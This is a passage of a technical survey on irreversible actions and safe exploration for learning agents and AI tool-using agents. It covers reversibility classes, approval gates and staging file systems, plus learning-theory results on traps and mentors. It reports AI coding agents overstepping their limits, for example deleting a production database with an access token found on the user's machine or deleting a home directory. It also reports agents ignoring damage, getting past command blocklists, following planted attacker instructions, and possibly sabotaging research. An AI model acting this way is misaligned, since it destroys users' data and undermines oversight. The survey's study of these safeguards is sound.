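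The safety of a state can depend on the policy, so fencing off dangerous states, though simpler, is not enough. In a counter-example from Moldovan and Abbeel, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap because it keeps repeating a risky action. Similarly, if the robot slips into the valley once in every hundred crossings of an icy path, a single crossing is fairly safe, but the robot will eventually slip if it keeps crossing forever.

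Knowing that a way home exists is also not enough. Suppose two tunnels lead out of the valley, one to the station and one to a pit, and the robot can't tell which is which. It knows that one of them leads home, but it has only an even chance of choosing the right one.

Averaging over the possibilities also fails. If a lift either always works or never works, with equal probability, then each press of the button has a 50% chance of success in the averaged model. A robot that keeps pressing is therefore sure to get out eventually according to that model, but there is actually a 50% chance that the lift never works and the robot presses forever.

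Moldovan and Abbeel prove that, when uncertainty is treated properly, deciding whether any policy passes the test is NP-hard in general. They therefore compute a lower bound on the probability of returning, which takes little more work than planning in a known environment. They start from the averaged model and, at every step, subtract an allowance for how far the true probabilities may fall below the average. For the lift, the correct return probability is 0.5, the averaged model gives 1, and the lower bound is 0. So an agent that relies on the bound never overestimates its chance of returning, but it rejects some policies that are safe enough.

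Their tests included exploring a map of Martian terrain. For the method to work, the agent's beliefs must let it infer something about one place from observing others. Otherwise, it could learn about a slope only by driving onto it. The method also has the kind of weakness described in the previous section, because the published algorithm replans after every step and treats the agent's current position as home. If $\delta$ is below 1, the agent therefore gets a new allowance for the risk of becoming stuck each time it moves.

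### Learning the way back by practice

Five years later, in *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) had an agent learn through practice which actions it could undo, instead of calculating this. The agent learns two policies and alternates between them. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to bring everything back to the start. The reset policy earns a high reward in states that resemble the start, such as standing upright for a walking robot.

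The reset policy also helps detect actions that may be irreversible. While practising resets, the agent learns a value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, which estimates how well a reset would go after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, this value estimates the probability of a successful reset. Whenever the forward policy proposes an action whose value is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the agent rejects the action and switches to the reset policy. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort.

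Early aborts do not catch everything, so the agent also needs a way to recognise that it is stuck. If none of its last $N$ attempts to return has reached a safe starting state, it treats its present state as irreversible and calls for a hard reset, in which a person restores a safe starting state. Eysenbach and colleagues describe repeated failure as a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for irreversibility. Attempts to leave an irreversible state always fail, but a reset policy can also fail from a reversible state because it has not yet learned the way back.

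In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. A harder test used a simulated arm that pushes a puck and may knock it out of reach. With $N=1$, the agent needed 64% fewer hard resets than with the standard practice of resetting after every episode. Increasing $N$ to 4 cut hard resets by a further factor of 2.5 and lowered the reward by less than 25%.

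These figures count calls for help, not permanent mistakes. With $N=4$, a puck that is out of reach stays there through four failed attempts before anyone fetches it, which lowers the number of resets without preventing any losses. The threshold results are better evidence of prevention, because an early abort happens before the action.

The method relies on a value that the agent learns from experience, so the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed rescuing. To make estimates of this value less erratic in new situations, Eysenbach and colleagues trained up to 50 separate estimators and compared rules for combining them. The most cautious rule aborts if any estimator gives a value below a threshold, and in the grid world it stopped the agent from exploring when that threshold was high. The method also treats all hard resets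 as equally bad, although a robot breaking a wine glass is worse than one pushing a block out of reach.

### Asking a person where the point of no return was

A person can often see at a glance that a mug on the floor is out of a robot's reach. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces PAINT, a method that relies on this kind of judgement. PAINT needs to ask a person few questions, because once an agent enters a state it can't return from, every later state is also irreversible until someone intervenes. Each stretch of experience therefore has at most one point of no return.

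PAINT uses binary search to find the point of no return in a record of the agent's states. A person labels the state halfway through the record as reversible or irreversible. If it is reversible, the point of no return must come later, so the person next labels the state in the middle of the second half. For a record of 100,000 steps, about 17 answers are enough to label every state.

The agent uses the labels in two ways. During learning, the method replaces the reward for entering an irreversible state with $R_{\min}-\epsilon$, which is slightly worse than the worst reward the task can give. Since the agent can't leave, it goes on receiving that amount, and the total value of the mistake is

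$$\frac{R_{\min}-\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The labels also train a classifier that estimates whether a new state is reversible. When the estimate drops below 0.5, the agent asks for a reset.

In a simulated maze with trenches, people would have had to answer only about 3,260 questions to label 200,000 states. In two tasks with a robot arm, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets, roughly one for every 25,000 steps, and Leave No Trace needed far more. A simulated running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets.

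The classifier can be wrong in either direction. In the maze, it correctly marked the route to the goal as reversible, but it marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. Xie and colleagues point out that this did no harm there, since the agent had no reason to visit those places. Mistaking irreversible states for reversible ones is worse, because the agent then carries on without asking for help. The classifier may make this mistake when irreversible states first turn up late in training.

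PAINT also gets its labels at the reset, when the mug is already on the floor. This is acceptable because a person can pick it up. "Irreversible" here means that the agent cannot undo the mistake by itself, and the method would have nothing to learn from if the first mistake ended the run.

Xie and colleagues also assume that the agent can do its task as well as possible without ever leaving the reversible states. This holds for putting a mug in its place, but not for the records agent, which saves money by deleting things.

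### Counting the cost of a return

Labeling actions only as reversible or irreversible puts an action that takes one click to undo in the same class as one that takes six months of paperwork. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) works out the cost of reversing actions in automated planning models that list each action's possible outcomes without giving their probabilities.

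Canonaco and colleagues start from an existing distinction between weak and strong reversibility. An action is weakly reversible if, after each of its possible outcomes, events could lead back to the earlier state. It is strongly reversible if the agent has a policy that guarantees the return, provided that chance is fair, meaning that an agent that keeps repeating an action will eventually see each of its possible outcomes. They then add a limit $k$ on the cost of returning. For weak reversal, at least one route back from each outcome must cost at most $k$. For strong reversal, every course the return might take must cost at most $k$.

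Their example is a shopping agent that has found an item and can add it to a cart. Adding may fail because the item has just sold out. If it succeeds, the agent can undo it by removing the item, and if it fails, the agent can search again. Removing and searching each cost 1, so adding the item is strongly reversible with a budget of 1.

The cost of undoing an order depends on whether the item has shipped. If it has not, the agent can cancel, search and add the item to the cart again, at a cost of 3. If it has, the agent must return the item at a cost of 10 before searching and adding it again, for a total of 12. The weak budget is 12 because it has to cover both outcomes. But adding the item may fail any number of times, and each failure means another search, so no finite budget covers the worst case, even though the agent will eventually get back to a full cart.

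Canonaco and colleagues suggest letting an agent act alone when the strong budget is small, and considering human approval otherwise. A small weak budget is much less reassuring because it shows only that a return within that budget is possible. The rule can be overcautious, though, because it ignores probabilities. If adding the item fails one time in ten, the expected cost of getting back after shipping is $10+2/0.9$, or about 12.2, only slightly more than the best case.

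### Reversibility classes for software tools

Agents that work with files, databases and email have hundreds of tools, and few of them come with a model from which anyone could calculate a reversal cost. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose that people declare in advance what it would take to undo each tool's effects. They use five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
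|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorisation |

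An action qualifies for R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A log of what the agent did meets at most the first condition.

A gate checks each proposed call before it runs. It looks up the arguments as well as the tool, since the same database tool can read a table or erase one, and classifies the call by the most serious effect that applies. An unknown tool counts as R4. In the version that Waghmare and Sufi tested, the gate requires approval for R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the user's existing permissions. An operator can lower a file edit to R1 by arranging for a copy, but the system must confirm the copy before the edit. Otherwise the original class applies.

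Once the agent has read data, the gate also rates any call that could send data outside as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older model, including 29 in which they could identify the action that carried out an attacker's planted instructions. Their gate would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that asks before every change would have caught 18. The gate would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times.

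The labels may be unreliable. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a register of 536 tools and put 115 of the 203 that change anything in R4. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, he agreed with the register on 75 and chose a higher class for 67. That is a lot of disagreement when a difference of one class can decide whether the agent asks at all, and Sufi was not an independent reviewer, since he had helped compile the register.

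Before each tool call, the gate in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches a hand-written list of which tools undo which and tries to assemble a complete sequence of undo steps. It gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step and blocks the call if that score is below 0.8. Finding a sequence does not prove that it will work. On simulated customer-service tasks, the gate improved average performance in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain, mostly for weaker models handling airline bookings. Stronger models often did worse with the gate, since completing a task may require an action that it blocks.

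### Why planning cannot remove the cost

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider a user who changes the instructions while an agent is partway through a task. They sort the agent's actions into four classes, which roughly match R0, R1, R2 and R4. If an earlier action conflicts with the new instructions, its class determines how much work the agent must do to adapt. Having read a file adds no work. A reversible action adds the work of carrying out its inverse. A compensable action adds some work that no planner can avoid once the agent has acted, and an irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the new instructions in full.

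This principle follows directly from the definitions, as Zhai and colleagues show in a short proof. In practice, it means that giving the agent a better model or a longer memory will not make a completed deletion easier to reverse. Someone has to change the tools, or the agent has to put off the irreversible steps.

Planning can keep an agent from redoing work unnecessarily. In tests with simulated tools, Zhai and colleagues had the agent go back only to the earliest action that conflicted with the new instructions and could not simply be undone. The results were as good as those from starting over, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer steps.

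The two schemes classify sent emails differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4, because the recipient may have read it. The right classification seems to depend on what the email contains.

 

A correction is enough if the agent gave a customer the wrong date, but not if it attached another customer's file.

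### Five acts of the records agent

For the records agent, Waghmare and Sufi's classes might come out as follows:

| Act | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move a batch to another folder and log the old location | R1 | The agent can move it back, and nobody outside has seen the change |
| Move a batch to cheap storage with a fixed retrieval fee | R2 | The company can get it back at a known price |
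| Withdraw a department's access to a batch | R3 | The scheme puts changes of access here, and staff may miss a deadline in the meantime |
| Delete a batch that has an untested backup | R4 until someone tests the backup | Nobody knows whether the copy is complete or readable |
| Email a batch to a customer | R4 | Deleting the message does not erase what the customer has read |

A successful test would move the deletion to R1 if the agent can restore the batch by itself, or to R3 if an administrator has to do it. The company has to test its backup before the agent deletes the original. Otherwise it may discover too late that the deletion is permanent, just as a robot that drives into the valley to see whether there is a lift may find that it cannot get out.

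### When undo restores the wrong thing

Waghmare and Sufi also tried undo procedures on small test files and databases. Several returned the system to its starting state but destroyed something in the process.

In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a person then edited a different paragraph, and the experimenters restored the copy they had saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the test, this removed the agent's mistake but also erased the person's work. Merging the changes instead removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged so that someone could resolve the conflict.

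A database test had the same flaw, but it was harder to spot. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo step removed the table. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check against the original state would have passed even though the new row was gone.

In Git, which programmers use to track versions, the standard command for undoing the agent's latest commit (a saved set of changes) usually worked. But if a colleague had committed something after the agent did, the same command took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. Whether closing a browser tab could be undone depended on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three brought back text from a richer editor.

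These cases were deliberately chosen and used test data, so they cannot show how often undo fails in practice. But they show that the condition everyone has used from Moldovan and Abbeel onwards, "can return to the earlier state", is too weak when other people are working in the same place. Anyone approving an undo procedure should also ask what would happen to work done after the original action.

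### What agents deleted in 2026, and what came back

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. The first messages from Railway, which hosted the data, suggested that it could not recover the database or any backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Two days later the data was back, apparently in full.

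*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, explains why the deletion had looked permanent. A person who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website could undo it within 48 hours. The agent used an access token it had found on the user's machine to send the same instruction through the programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. The deletion also made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

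So for PocketOS the act was irreversible, and for Railway it was not. Other customers can't count on the same rescue. One who wrote on Railway's forum as docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, had lost bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database. The reply was that Railway could restore a deleted volume but could not roll back a command within one, unless the customer had set up backups. (Nobody in the thread blames an AI agent.)

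*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a working database for a test copy and destroyed it, and that backups restored only some of the data. In November, law professor William Baude lost his syllabus and a year of lecture notes because of a Claude agent but recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

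*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In the reports where the outcome of recovery was clear, 31% of losses were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were at least partly permanent. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they quickly restored, so the share of permanent losses in everyday use is probably lower. Agents were also poor at noticing the damage. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

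### Tests of destructive behaviour

Developers have begun to measure how readily their models take such actions. Anthropic selected transcripts of coding sessions because they contained destructive actions, had two models continue from a chosen point, and used another model to judge what they did next. According to a summary by hugobowne, in *Claude Code*, Claude Opus 4.6 did something destructive in roughly 40% to 48% of continuations, and Claude Mythos Preview in roughly 15% to 25%. Because of how the transcripts were selected, these percentages are useful for comparing the models but don't measure how often either acts destructively in ordinary work.

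Vaughan (2026) notes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that OpenAI's June 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's tests and risks, classed unauthorised destructive actions as severity level 3 misaligned behaviour. In simulated use, GPT-5.6 Sol took actions of that severity more often than the model before it. Reports of deleted files followed in July. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), this happened most often when the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox to limit which files it could reach. The agent tried to point the user's home directory variable to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

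An agent can permanently delete important files while believing it is clearing out a temporary folder. A list of dangerous commands doesn't solve this problem, because the same command can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another. Zhong and colleagues found that lists also fail because different commands can have the same effect. If a filter blocks the usual delete command, an agent can delete the files with a line of Python.

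### What snapshots and staged commits can restore

Making an action reversible may be easier than predicting whether it can be undone. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer, a technique called staging. The original files stay as they are until the user reviews the changes and commits them. YoloFS also takes snapshots so the agent can see what each command did and go back to an earlier point.

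They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. In 8 of them, the agent noticed and undid the damage by itself. In the other 3, the agent took the damage to be part of the job, but the changes were still staged, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and needed to consult the user less.

Staging lets an agent find out what a deletion would do without deleting anything, which neither Leave No Trace nor PAINT could offer. But it covers only changes that pass through the layer. If the agent reads a password and sends it to a stranger, the stranger will still have it after a snapshot restores every file on the machine. A snapshot also can't undo payments, emails or commands sent to a remote database. YoloFS's only protection against leaks is that it can ask the user before the agent opens a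 sensitive file.

The protection also ends when the user commits. Zhong and colleagues note that people who face too many approval requests often start approving everything, and a reviewer who sees 50 deletions every night may well do the same. Even a careful reviewer may see nothing wrong on the night of the deletion, because the files look useless until the court order arrives.

A delay like Railway's 48 hours is long enough for a company to notice that its whole database is gone. For a single batch of old records, the delay would have to last as long as it usually takes someone to ask for them. If the records agent deletes 50 batches a night and the company holds each for another 90 days, it will pay to store about 4,500 batches it has already decided to delete. It still won't be able to hand over a batch if the order for it comes on day 91.

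## Deciding how the agent may learn without resets

Backups and holding periods make some mistakes repairable, but the records agent will still face deletions that nobody can undo. It cannot learn which of these are safe by trying them. A better learning algorithm would not help, because a wrong deletion would still be permanent.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose an agent stands in a room with two one-way doors. One leads to Heaven, where it earns a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns 0 forever. It can also stay in the room and earn ½ per step. In world A the left door leads to Heaven, and in world B the right door does. Nothing in the room shows which world the agent is in.

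While the agent stays in the room, it sees the same things in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. Let $p_L$ be the probability that it goes through the left door within $T$ steps, $p_R$ the probability that it goes through the right door, and $p_0$ the probability that it never leaves. In world A, an agent that takes the right door or stays put earns at least $T/2$ less than the best policy. In world B, the same holds for the left door. Therefore

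$$\text{Regret}_A\ge (p_R+p_0)\,\tfrac{T}{2},\qquad \text{Regret}_B\ge (p_L+p_0)\,\tfrac{T}{2}.$$

The three probabilities add up to 1, so the two regrets add up to at least $T/2$, and one of them must be at least $T/4$. Over a million steps, every possible learner loses at least 250,000 in one of the two worlds. Running for longer doesn't help, since the loss grows in proportion to time, and neither does waiting, since the agent learns nothing in the room. (The version in Plaut and colleagues has only the two doors.)

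Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term "traps" for places like Hell. Without further assumptions, traps prevent any algorithm from guaranteeing that its regret grows more slowly than time, even if only finitely many environments are possible.

The proof rules out a guarantee that covers both worlds, but an agent can still act sensibly. If it has good reason to think world A is 99% likely, it should take the left door, and it will usually be right. But it has to get that reason without trying the doors.

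### How the usual theorems get around it

With resets, an agent that picks the wrong door loses the rest of one episode. If episodes last 100 steps, it loses at most 100 steps' worth of reward and takes the other door next time. In a communicating MDP, the agent can get back from Hell. If the return takes 50 steps on average, it loses about 50 steps' worth of reward, plus whatever it loses while finding the way. Neither loss grows with $T$, so the average loss per step approaches zero. Dai instead treats the reset as an action the agent chooses, and counts how many resets it uses.

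Simpler learning problems, in which actions don't affect later states, have their own version of the assumption. Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that assuming bounded rewards is enough in these problems. If no single action can lose more than a fixed amount of reward, the agent can tolerate the loss from trying each one once.

In other theorems, Hell has no exit, but regret is measured only from the agent's current state, so an agent already in Hell incurs no further regret.

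### Curiosity and asymptotic optimality

A well-known standard of this kind is asymptotic optimality. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examine a strong form, which requires

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_\nu(h_{<t})\;\longrightarrow\;0$$

with probability 1 in every environment $\nu$ that a computer program could describe. Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect from then on, and $V^*_\nu$ is the most that any policy could expect. A weaker form requires only that the average gap go to zero.

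Both values start from the same history, including any disaster in it, so an agent that walks into Hell on its first step still passes.

Worse, Cohen and colleagues prove that the standard practically forces the agent into danger. Suppose an agent has tried some risky plan 999 times and will never try it again. In a second world, identical so far, the thousandth attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. The agent has had the same experiences in both worlds, so it won't make the thousandth attempt in the second one either, and it will fall short of that reward forever. An agent that must do well in every computable world therefore has to keep trying every plan, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

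The only other possibility is that the agent loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world that lost this ability would have lost many others too. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption.

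One of the three researchers remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

The theorem doesn't say when the destruction will happen, and it could be very far off. The theorem also depends on taking every computable world seriously, however far-fetched. An agent that weighs worlds by their probability can stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of ½, and another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, if that time ever comes. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is below 1%, and another attempt is worth less than 0.46. The agent does better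 to give up on the action, although it may then miss the higher reward forever. Where some mistakes are permanent, it seems reasonable to give up asymptotic optimality to avoid destruction.

### The low-stakes condition in alignment research

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, sometimes set catastrophes aside as a separate problem. Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This requires that, if the system starts to misbehave, retraining changes its behavior before anything irreversibly bad happens.

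The formal version uses two numbers. The largest difference that a single decision can make to expected utility is $\rho$, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. The latency $k$ is the number of steps before the system can learn from a decision. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is to come within the order of

$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T}$$

of the total utility that an aligned system would achieve.

For example, the records agent makes 50 deletions a night, or 182,500 in ten years. Suppose its developers retrain it every night, so $k=50$. If the worst deletion costs $10, because someone can request the document again, the formula gives about $214,000, or $1.17 per deletion. If the worst deletion loses a $10 million lawsuit, it gives about $214 billion, which is too large to be useful. Like the assumption of bounded rewards in learning theory, the condition requires each mistake to be small enough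 for later good behavior to make up for it.

Christiano chose this case because it isolates the problem of finding a good training objective. When the stakes are low, developers don't need to foresee every unusual situation, since the system will adapt after a few minor mistakes. He doesn't think low stakes make the world safe, because things could still go badly wrong through thousands of small steps that people don't understand well enough to correct.

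Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build this condition into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Developers train the agent through debates between two AI systems, which a simulated human judge decides. The argument makes four claims:

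- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
- When they play that well, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps that share from rising above a limit $\varepsilon$.
- An error rate of $\varepsilon$ cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim is the low-stakes condition. To make it plausible, Buhl and colleagues put the agent in an offline datacentre. Developers send in a question, the agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. This limits how many harmful actions the agent can coordinate. If it takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, the developers must expect about ten bad actions and show that those ten cannot do serious harm, even if the agent chooses them as cleverly as it can.

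The reset does not cover the paper, because the paper has left the datacentre. The developers therefore check it in several separate debates and use it only if it passes all of them. Buhl and colleagues say that the third claim fails when a few errors can cause great harm, because retraining comes too late. They also think nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind, even for the low-stakes case.

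### What a mentor adds

In the room with two doors, an agent needs to ask only one question if it can ask someone who knows the way. Learning from a mentor uses the same idea. When asked, the mentor, which can be a person or a system, shows the agent what it would do in the current state, so the agent learns about a dangerous action without taking it.

An agent that asks at every step does exactly as well as its mentor but saves the mentor no work. Plaut and colleagues therefore want both the agent's shortfall in total reward relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks to grow more slowly than $T$. They assume no resets and no way back from bad states. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and each follow their own path, so if the agent ends up in Hell, its reward is still compared with what the mentor earns in Heaven.

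### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, first studied an agent whose only task is to avoid catastrophe. Let $\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$ be the chance of getting through step $t$ without one, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of these numbers, whether or not the risks at different steps are independent. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's:

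$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)\big)\;-\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the agent's total regret to go to zero as the planned running time gets longer. This is stricter than the usual requirement that the average regret per step shrinks. They need the stricter version because a risk per step that shrinks too slowly as runs get longer still adds up to an almost certain catastrophe. The agent also gets feedback only by asking questions, because in real life one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

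A mentor alone is not enough to achieve this. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor never would. In their proof, situations are points on a line divided into many short sections. Each section has its own safe action, and knowing it doesn't help the agent find the safe action in the next section.

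Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent will guess wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 0.000025, with a maximum of 0.00005 in the middle of a section. Over a million steps, these small risks still reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 0.001%.

The agent therefore needs a mentor whose behavior follows a reasonably simple pattern. Learning theorists measure this simplicity with quantities such as the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of rules can sort in every possible way. Rules of the form "delete invoices older than $x$ years" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can delete the newer of two invoices and keep the older. When the VC dimension is finite, the theorems also require that new situations not be too concentrated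 in a few places.

### When to follow the default and when to ask

The agent also has to be able to apply an answer to similar cases. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation and write it as

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

In words, if the agent is in state $s$ and copies what the mentor did in state $s'$, the extra risk is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two states. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of distance would have to place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or have a full description of the space, but it must be able to tell how far its current state is from the nearest relevant state it has asked about.

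The algorithm combines this with a default learner, which would do well if no mistake were serious. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It asks the default learner for a proposed action.
2. It looks through the states in which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, and in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If the nearest of these is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, it asks the mentor, copies the answer and remembers it.
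4. Otherwise it follows the default learner, and occasionally asks a question anyway so that the default learner keeps improving.

Whether a state counts as familiar depends on the proposed action. If the records manager has kept a hundred invoices like the current one, the agent may keep it without asking. But it must ask before deleting the invoice, unless she has shown it a deletion in a similar case.

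### From rare mistakes to high reward

Plaut and colleagues prove their main theorem with three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. The numbers below are for a million steps and states that vary in one dimension. They leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the amounts grow but don't predict results for a real system.

The easiest problem is to predict the mentor's action when the mentor reveals it after every prediction. If the mentor's policy is simple enough, good methods make very few mistakes. In the first reduction, the mentor reveals its action on only $k$ randomly chosen steps, which multiplies the number of mistakes by $T/k$. When $k$ is about 32,000, the agent sees the mentor's action on 3.2% of steps and makes about 32 mistakes.

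The second reduction adds the rule about asking in unfamiliar states, with $\varepsilon=0.001$. A mistake can now happen only close to a state where the mentor took the same action, so each mistake adds at most about 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, and the 32 mistakes together add at most about 3.2%. Covering the whole space with familiar states takes only about 1,000 extra questions.

The third reduction derives a reward guarantee from the safety guarantee without changing the algorithm. This is surprising, because an agent can usually avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. The reduction works because this agent never observes the risks, so it acts the same way whatever they are, and its safety guarantee covers every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalisation. In one such pattern, straying from the states the mentor would have reached counts as a catastrophe. The guarantee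 therefore implies that the agent rarely strays, so it earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If it has a 3.2% chance of straying and could then lose the entire reward of a million, its expected loss is about 32,000.

### Why rich environments need so many questions

For states that vary in $n$ dimensions, the number of questions and the regret both grow at most on the order of

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}} .$$

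The bound on the added chance of catastrophe shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constants again, this gives:

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Added chance of catastrophe | Steps until the agent asks 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3.2% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

Ten dimensions are not many, since one batch of records might differ from another in age, size, department, customer, country, contract type and several other ways. At 50 decisions a night, the records agent takes about 55 years to make a million decisions. With one dimension, it would ask the manager about one or two batches a night over that period, but with ten it would ask about 27 of the 50 each night. The theorem guarantees that the agent would eventually become self-sufficient, but that would happen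 long after anyone could benefit.

Asking more questions lowers the bound on the added risk. In one dimension, the 2024 algorithm's bound falls from 3.2% to about 1% if it asks roughly 100,000 questions instead of 32,000.

Learning in high dimensions seems to be hard whether or not mistakes can be undone. Plaut and colleagues mention a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko that assumes every error is recoverable and has the same exponent in its regret bound. Any agent that learns only from nearby examples needs a great many of them to cover a large space. These are worst-case figures, and an agent that starts with a large set of past decisions could skip many of the questions. The company probably has such a set in its deletion logs, although the theorem does not cover an agent that starts with one.

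### Advisors that avoid traps

An agent that copies its mentor is not guaranteed to outperform it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) describes an agent that can learn to act almost optimally even if its advisor usually doesn't. For this to work, the advisor must never take an action that ruins long-term prospects, and in every state it must have at least a small probability of choosing a nearly optimal action.

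The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. At regular intervals it picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and works out which actions would be best if it were true. It takes such an action only if the action is safe under all the remaining hypotheses, judging by what the advisor might do. Otherwise it delegates, letting the advisor act. Each time it delegates, it can expect to learn at least a minimum amount about which hypothesis is true. Since there is only a limited amount to learn, it needs to delegate only a limited number of times.

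Kosoy's regret grows on the order of $T^{3/4}$ regardless of the number of dimensions, the same rate Plaut and colleagues get in one dimension. But the list of hypotheses must include the true one, and updating the probabilities of a realistic list may take far too much computation. The 2019 paper proves a regret bound for finitely many environments, each with finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states because a real agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice.

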